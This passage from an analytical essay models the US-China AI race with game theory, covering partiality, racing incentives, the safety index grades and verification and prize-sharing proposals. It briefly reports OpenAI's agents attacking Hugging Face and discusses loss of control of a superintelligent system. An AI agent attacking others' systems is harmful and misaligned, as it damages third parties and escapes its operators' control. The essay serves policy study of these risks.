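People also tend to err in their own favor when they judge their own safety. When Ola Svenson asked American students in 1981 to compare their driving with that of the others in the room, 88% placed themselves in the safer half. Keith Stanovich and Richard West (2008) told some Americans that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and asked whether the United States should ban it. About three-quarters said yes. Others read that an American car was equally dangerous and that Germany was considering a ban, and only about half thought Germany should ban it.

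This is close to the two-project case, with a car in place of an AI system. The risk was identical, but people were more willing to let others bear it when the dangerous car was American. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak, 2013) reports that intelligent people favour their own side about as much as anyone else, so having brilliant researchers gives an AI company no special reason to trust its opinion of itself.

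Career concerns can also affect how officials assess China. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 American foreign-policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500. They found more variety of opinion than they had been led to expect, but many participants complained of "groupthink" or "hawkflation", and about a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure over their views. If people who privately think *e* is 0.1 keep quiet while those who think it is 0.5 speak up, a president who listens to the public debate will get too high a figure.

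The American and Chinese publics share their governments' suspicions. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* reports that Americans' opinion of China has grown more negative and that Chinese views of the United States are also quite negative. *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) found the same hostility in a survey of 2,506 Chinese people that ended on 1 January 2026. These results could come from bias in each public or from a real threat that each country poses to the other. Either way, the surveys show that neither government can expect its own public to correct an estimate of *e* that is too high.

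Delaney's method is better than most because he wrote down his reasons, included several that favour China, and let critics respond. But he still judged the two countries partly by how many people in each share his ethical views. A Confucian scholar who used the same test would probably reach a different conclusion, and someone from a third country would have no obvious reason to prefer either standard.

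### How the companies look to outsiders

Outsiders can assess safety more easily than values, at least in part. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, asks a panel of independent experts to grade leading developers twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies in six areas of safety practice, and none earned better than a C+. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

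These grades give some support to the belief that American companies are safer, since American developers took the top four places. But nationality is a poor guide further down. The Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to Musk's xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe. xAI came seventh, behind two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Z.ai. Musk founded xAI to counter rivals he considered less trustworthy, so its saviour premium looks especially hard to defend.

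A good grade does not guarantee a safe system. OpenAI ranked first in the index's risk assessment section, yet its agents attacked Hugging Face that summer. Anthropic, which ranked first overall, paused the release of new frontier models a few months later to improve safety. Both companies deserve some credit for looking for problems, and a company that looked less hard might have had fewer to report. But in July, neither company had good reason to assume that its safeguards were good enough to make it the obvious choice to go first.

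Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers found Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. A company that says it must win because it is more careful than its rivals should become less confident in that argument each time it relaxes a rule to keep up with them.

The graders have opinions of their own. Tegmark, the critic of the AGI race, co-founded and leads the institute, but he has no AI company to promote, so his views are more likely to make all the grades too low than to favour one developer. A larger problem is that the index grades governance and openness along with technical safety, and nobody knows how to turn a grade into a probability of catastrophe. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI might mean its system would be five percentage points safer, or no safer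 at all, so with *D* at 1,000, its saviour premium could be anything from 0 to 50.

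## What happens when every side favours itself?

An American official who prefers the American project should expect a Chinese official to prefer the Chinese one for similar reasons, and each can affect what the other achieves. The two-project case considers only one side's choice and fixes the risk at 10% whoever goes ahead. But if both governments want to go first, each has a reason to hurry, which can raise the risk for everyone, including the citizens each government meant to favour.

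### When partiality backfires

Suppose a careful project has the usual 10% chance of killing everyone and a hurried one has a 15% chance. If both governments are careful, or both hurry, each is equally likely to finish first. If only one hurries, that one is certain to finish first. As before, each government values its own success at 100, its rival's at 80 and extinction at 0. The table gives the expected value of each combination, first for America and then for China.

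| | China is careful | China hurries |
|---|---|---|
| America is careful | 81, 81 | 68, 85 |
| America hurries | 85, 68 | 76.5, 76.5 |

If both are careful, for example, there is a 90% chance of a success worth 90 on average, which comes to 81.

Whatever China does, America does better by hurrying. It gets 85 instead of 81 if China is careful, and 76.5 instead of 68 if China hurries. China is in the same position, so both hurry and get 76.5, when both would have got 81 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here only because each government prefers its own success. If neither cared who succeeded, the outcome would be worth 90 to both if both were careful and 85 if either hurried, so neither would have a reason to hurry.

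Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued that ordinary morality creates the same problem. He imagined two parents who cannot communicate. Each can save their own child from some harm or save the other's child from a somewhat greater one. If both put their own child first, both children suffer the greater harm. Parfit thought governments often harm their citizens in this way. He called such a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" (quoted in Adams, 1989, *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*), meaning that if everyone successfully follows it, each person's aims are certain to turn out worse than if nobody had.

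Parfit thinks that whether this refutes partiality or only revises it depends on what kind of theory partiality is. A theory of self-interest tells each person what is rational for them, and its defenders can accept that people who all follow it do worse together. But on most views, a moral theory is supposed to answer the question "How should we all act?", and a good answer cannot leave everyone worse off by their own standards. So a government can dismiss the result in the table if it claims only to pursue the national interest, but not if it claims a moral duty to put its citizens first.

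Parfit proposes a revised view, on which people should ideally all do whatever best achieves the aims of each when partiality is self-defeating. This means giving no priority to their own aims. But each person has to do this only if enough others will too. With two governments, each has to do it only if the other will. Under the revised view, America therefore does not have to be careful alone and settle for 68 while China gets 85.

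A defender of the original duty might say that putting citizens second is wrong, and that a government must not act wrongly even if the results are bad. Parfit replies that this assumes the duty still holds in such cases, which is the point in dispute. He adds that it matters whether the people we have duties to protect come to harm, so these duties are not mere tests of obedience. His reply seems especially strong here, because if every official's loyalty to their own citizens makes all those citizens more likely to die, it is hard to see what purpose the loyalty serves.

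Parfit makes an exception for parents. Suppose two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own or three of the other's. Parents who love their children will probably save their own, so two children live when six could have. Parfit still thinks it is better on the whole that parents have such love. He doesn't excuse governments in the same way, because they ought to be able to stop favouring their citizens when that would be better for all their citizens.

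His revision also requires less of partial people than it seems to. If the parents could talk, each would do best for their own child by promising to drop the priority if the other did too. An American official could likewise sign an agreement with China purely for the sake of Americans, because it would raise America's expected value from 76.5 to 81. Each side would still gain by secretly breaking the agreement, since that would raise its expected value to 85. Parfit relies on the duty to keep promises to prevent this, but governments would also want evidence that the other side was complying.

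The argument applies only when every member of the group would end up worse off. If America were sure to finish first even if both sides hurried, the race would be worth 85 to it, and it would do worse by agreeing to be careful and accepting an even chance. A government that is confident of winning therefore has no reason of this kind to hold back, and two governments may both be confident even though only one can win.

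### How much safety would rivals give up?

The table assumes that hurrying adds five percentage points of risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead works out how much safety rivals would give up if each could choose its own level.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team picks a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its system will work without causing a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by reducing safety. A rival's success is again worth 1 − *e* to each team, where *e* is enmity.

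In the simplest version nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real situation, since developers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same *s*, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is better than losing by *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the cut is worth

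ε × *se* ÷ μ.

But the team might have won anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. This costs it

ε ÷ *n*.

The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

*s* = μ ÷ (*en*).

If μ is at least as large as *en*, cutting corners never pays and every team chooses full safety.

With two teams and μ equal to 1, the risk of disaster is zero when *e* is 0.5 or less, 37.5% when *e* is 0.8, and 50% when *e* is 1. So in this version a moderate preference for one's own side does no harm, but the danger rises quickly beyond that. The safe level of enmity also falls as the number of teams grows. Five teams start cutting corners once *e* exceeds 0.2, and at 0.5 the risk is already 60%. This is a reason to worry about the many American and Chinese companies near the frontier, even if their governments' hostility is mild.

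Knowing more about capabilities increases the risk of disaster. With two teams, μ at 1 and *e* at 0.5, the risk rises from zero to about 42% if everyone knows how capable both teams are, and to about 56% if each knows only its own capability. When capabilities are public, the leader can see how much safety it must give up to keep its rival from trying to overtake it. Suppose the leader is narrowly ahead, by 0.1, and its safety level is *s*. The rival could win only by being 0.1 less safe than the leader, which would be worth *s* − 0.1 to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth 0.5*s*. Overtaking is the better choice for the rival whenever *s* is above 0.2, so the leader lowers its safety to 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster.

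Nobody can measure μ for real AI projects, so the percentages are not forecasts. The teams in the model also have no way to stop, so one of them will finish no matter how careful they all are.

### Does a shared disaster deter anyone?

Tan argues that rivals won't slow down even as the possible disaster gets worse, because they would suffer it whichever of them caused it. In the model behind the saviour premium, *V* is the prize, *I* the cost of launching, *D* the loss to each rival from a catastrophe, and π the chance that a system is safe. Suppose for now that both systems are equally safe and the follower gets none of the prize. The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π) × *D*, is then the same for leader and follower, so it cancels when a rival compares the two positions. Going first is better whenever *V* is above *I* ÷ π. If *I* is 1 and π is 0.9, that trigger is 1.11, however large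 *D* is.

For launching to be worthwhile in itself, the leader's expected value has to be above zero, so *V* must be above

(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) ÷ π.

This break-even value is 12.2 if *D* is 100 and 112.2 if *D* is 1,000. Between the trigger and the break-even value, a rational rival launches even though it expects to lose. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the prize is worth 5 and *D* is 100, the leader expects to lose 6.5, but the follower expects to lose 10. A worse catastrophe widens this region but does not make rivals delay launching.

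The published algebra contains two errors, but neither changes this result. Tan's condition for the suicide region to exist includes *V*, which should have dropped out. When the follower gets nothing, the region exists whenever a catastrophe is possible and would cause any loss. Tan also subtracts the two thresholds in the wrong order when claiming that the gap between them grows with *D*. The gap does grow, because the break-even value rises with *D* and the trigger doesn't.

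The assumption that the rival will launch anyway matters far more. Tan defends it by saying his model describes a race already under way. He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to refrain. But whether an AI race differs in this way depends on how the rival would respond to restraint.

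Suppose there is a chance *w* that if you hold back, your rival will too, and that nothing then happens to either of you. Holding back now avoids some of the danger, and the trigger becomes

(*I* + *w* × (1 − π) × *D*) ÷ π.

If *w* is 10%, the trigger doubles to 2.2 when *D* is 100 and rises to 12.2 when *D* is 1,000. If *w* is 50%, the trigger is 6.7 when *D* is 100 and 56.7 when *D* is 1,000. So the size of the catastrophe stops mattering only if the rival is certain to go ahead, and even a small chance that the rival will hold back restores much of the catastrophe's deterrent effect.

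The same thing happens if the rival would launch regardless but would test its system for longer once the other side dropped out. If the extra testing raised the system's chance of being safe from 90% to 91%, the trigger would again be 2.2 or 12.2. This reverses the saviour premium, because the side that drops out makes its rival safer.

Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the rewards, because *D* cancels even if people conclude that it is larger than they had thought. The events of 2026 are a weak test of this. In the months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents, and Anthropic paused some of its releases and training. These steps suggest that fear of a disaster affects behaviour, but none required anyone to give up much of a lead.

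### When restraint can hold

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) is more hopeful because it doesn't assume that the rival is already racing. In its model, America and China each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects risk. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that stays at the normal pace against a faster rival has a smaller chance, *x*. If either goes faster, the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*.

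If China keeps to the normal pace, America can raise its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x* by speeding up. Restraint is stable if the cost of doing so is greater than the benefit:

*c* > (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*).

For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 60 and *x* is 0.2, the benefit is 12. If *c* is 5, each country is tempted to speed up regardless of what the other does, and they face a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 20, neither gains by being the first to speed up.

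But even then, each would speed up if it expected the other to. Once China is racing, America incurs *c* either way and can still gain 12 by racing too. *c* cancels for the same reason that *D* does in Tan's model, so in both models a country races if its rival is sure to. Abraham and colleagues add that when the danger is great enough, both countries could also hold back, each confident that the other will and with no reason to change course.

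The cancellation also depends on the assumption that both countries bear all of *c* if either speeds up, even if the careful one finishes first. If only a hurried system carried the extra danger, a careful America would avoid *c* in the 20% of cases where it beat a racing China. It would then do better to stay careful against a racing China if *c* was above 60.

Partiality affects the result through the difference between *A* and *B*. The more each country minds the other being first, the greater the danger has to be before restraint is stable. The same is true in the table at the start, where each government values its rival's success at 80 and neither can resist racing. If each valued it at 90, two careful projects would be worth 85.5 to each government and hurrying alone would be worth only 85, so a small reduction in enmity would be enough that neither wanted to start a race.

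In a second version, AGI might arrive in any of many rounds, and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Each country can then threaten to race permanently if the other speeds up once. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings high returns, because a country that speeds up then has more to lose. If both governments expect AGI within months, the threat of retaliation next year will do little to deter them.

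Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same estimate of the danger and know that they do. An American government that privately thought loss of control was likely would still race if it believed Beijing dismissed the idea. Root (2026) concludes in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that accounting for dangers that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

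### Winning a race and losing what it was for

People who want the United States to reach superintelligence first usually argue that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman challenge the case for racing by accepting this premise for the sake of argument and asking what else would follow from it.

If the United States were building an AI system that could destroy China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, China would have reason to stop it before it was finished, perhaps by attacking data centres or chip factories. The United States would find it hard to hide a project that size. If Chinese spies could steal the results, much of the American lead would disappear, but if they couldn't, China would have more reason to attack. China might hold off if it expected to win the race, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time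 to spare for safety.

A system that could defeat the world's armies would also be the worst one to lose control of. Its abilities would probably have to improve very quickly to give one country such an advantage before others could respond, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. If the system did obey its owners, it would give them power over other Americans, which is the domestic danger that Katzke and Futerman describe.

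A government has to get past war, loss of control and the collapse of democracy to achieve the success it wanted. With an invented 20% chance of failure at each stage, the chance of getting through all three would be 0.8³, or about 51%. An official who values an American success at 100 should count only the cases in which Americans survive it with their freedom.

Such a government might race anyway if it thought the alternative was worse. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If Chinese dominance is as bad as extinction, going ahead is the safer choice. That condition amounts to an *e* of 1. If a Chinese project also had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and *e* were 0.4, holding back would carry an expected loss of

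0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.092,

compared with 0.1 for going ahead. On those figures the United States should race only if *e* is above about 0.44.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. If their illustrative payoffs are read in the way their argument requires, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *q* is the chance that the rival will hold back, the expected payoff is 10*q* for holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, for racing. Holding back is better when *q* is above one in nine, so a state needs only slight confidence in its rival.

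That low figure comes from assuming that a race would be a disaster for both sides. In the earlier example, where each government valued its rival's success at 90, each also preferred mutual restraint, but would need to be about 89% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. So rivals can face a trust dilemma and still not trust each other enough. To restrain themselves, they also have to believe that a race would be much worse than restraint, and a government that thinks it can control whatever it builds will not believe that.

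### Can anyone check?

A common reply is that no government could tell whether its rival was keeping an agreement. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes an advocate of racing who says that "compliance with any treaty would be near-impossible to enforce" and that there is no pause button. If that is right, Parfit's conditional promise would be little use, because neither side would know whether the other had met the condition.

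Katzke and Futerman draw on research into why arms control is rare. Inspectors need to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but may learn enough to threaten its security. This risk is hardest to avoid when civilian and military uses of a technology look alike and the technology is already spread throughout the economy. They doubt that a treaty could cover AI as a whole, but think one limited to superintelligence could work, because building it would require enormous data centres that satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and devices built into chips could provide further evidence. The checks would not have to be perfect, because a state in a trust dilemma wants to cheat only if it thinks others are cheating.

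Verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with much less computing power. The leading companies also sell earlier versions of the systems they hope will become superintelligent, so a dangerous project may look like an ordinary business until late in its development. Satellite images can show the number of buildings more easily than how carefully the people inside are testing a model, so a limit on the size of data centres would be much easier to check than a promise not to hurry.

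Even successful monitoring could be dangerous. Tan expects it to calm a race at first, since a leader that can see its rival is far behind has time to be careful. But if the trailing country learns that its rival is about to finish, it may launch an unsafe system in a last attempt to avoid losing. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar danger when teams know how close they are, though they warn that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Ideally, inspections would confirm that each side was respecting a limit without revealing how near it was to success. If they can't, the prize for finishing first has to be smaller.

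### What partial rivals could agree to

Sharing the prize would reduce the incentive to hurry even if neither side became less partial. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement to divide the gains from AGI after somebody builds it. If the follower receives a share *S* of the prize, the trigger for going first becomes

*I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*) × π).

With an equal split, nobody would give up anything to be first. Tan calculates the smallest share that would eliminate the suicide region. With *I* at 1 and π at 0.9, that share is 47.6% if *D* is 100 and 49.8% if *D* is 1,000.

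A much less generous offer would have little effect. With *D* at 100, promising the follower 40% would raise the trigger only from 1.11 to 5.6. The leader's break-even value would also rise, to 20.4, because it would keep less of the prize, so rivals would still launch at an expected loss over a wide range. An offer of some benefits to countries that stop competing, such as Amodei's entente, would probably fall well short of the share needed.

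Some parts of the prize are also hard to divide. The winner could send money and medicines abroad, but two governments cannot each dominate the other militarily, and they may not be able to agree on whose values an AI should follow. The winner could break a promise to share, so rivals would be better protected if they had a way to enforce it before anyone won, for example by each controlling some of the computing power the system needed.

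Tan also proposes making developers deposit money that they would lose if they launched without an independent safety certificate. Unlike a shared catastrophe, this loss would fall only on whoever launched, so it would not cancel out. To make a developer as cautious as the two rivals together would want, the liability would have to be twice *D*, and Tan admits that nobody could post collateral worth twice a global catastrophe. Smaller deposits would still help against smaller disasters. Between states, someone would have to hold the money and have the power to keep it.

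A joint project would go further, because the partners would no longer be trying to beat each other. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams partly because it reduces the number of competitors and the enmity between them. But the partners would still have to decide who controlled the system. OpenAI's founders could not settle that question, even though they were friends who agreed about the danger. A partner could also learn the project's secrets, then leave and finish the system alone. Governments might start with joint research on keeping AI under control, because a partner that quit would then have less to exploit.

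Limits on both sides are easier to accept because neither side has to trust the other with the finished system. A government that favours its own nation could agree to such limits purely for that nation's benefit, provided it could check its rival's compliance and expected to do better than in a race. The agreement could begin by limiting something easy to observe, such as the largest data centres, and become stricter as each side gained confidence.

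Companies can take some of the steps proposed in 2026 alone, but others need agreement. In September Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These two commitments resemble the joint promise Parfit describes, but they cover the least demanding of the three steps, because evaluators might report that a company was hurrying, whereas an agreed pace would require it to slow down.

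The two governments have been more cautious. When they announced their dialogue later that month, the White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both said they would use it to exchange views on risks and benefits. The Straits Times reports that Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

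In November, before a meeting of the two presidents in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. This is a sensible place for governments that favour their own side to begin, since each gains if its rival's system is less likely to kill everyone. The incident channel could also reduce the chance that one side mistakes the other's accident for an attack.

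None of the terms they announced limits how fast either country may go, lets one inspect the other's projects or gives the loser a share of the prize, so the reasons to hurry remain. Better testing might still reduce the harm. If it lowered the risk from a hurried project from 15% to 10%, the two governments in the table at the start would lose nothing by hurrying, and both would get 81 even if they raced.

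An agreement that satisfied both governments might still be too risky for everyone else. Tan calculates how large a prize would justify launching for society as a whole, but he counts only the two rivals' losses. With *D* at 100, he gets 23.3. But more than three-quarters of the world's people live in other countries. If their losses were in proportion to their numbers, the prize would have to be worth more than 90. Two governments that had stopped racing and agreed to split the gains equally could therefore launch when a Kenyan who counted everyone's losses would still want them to wait.
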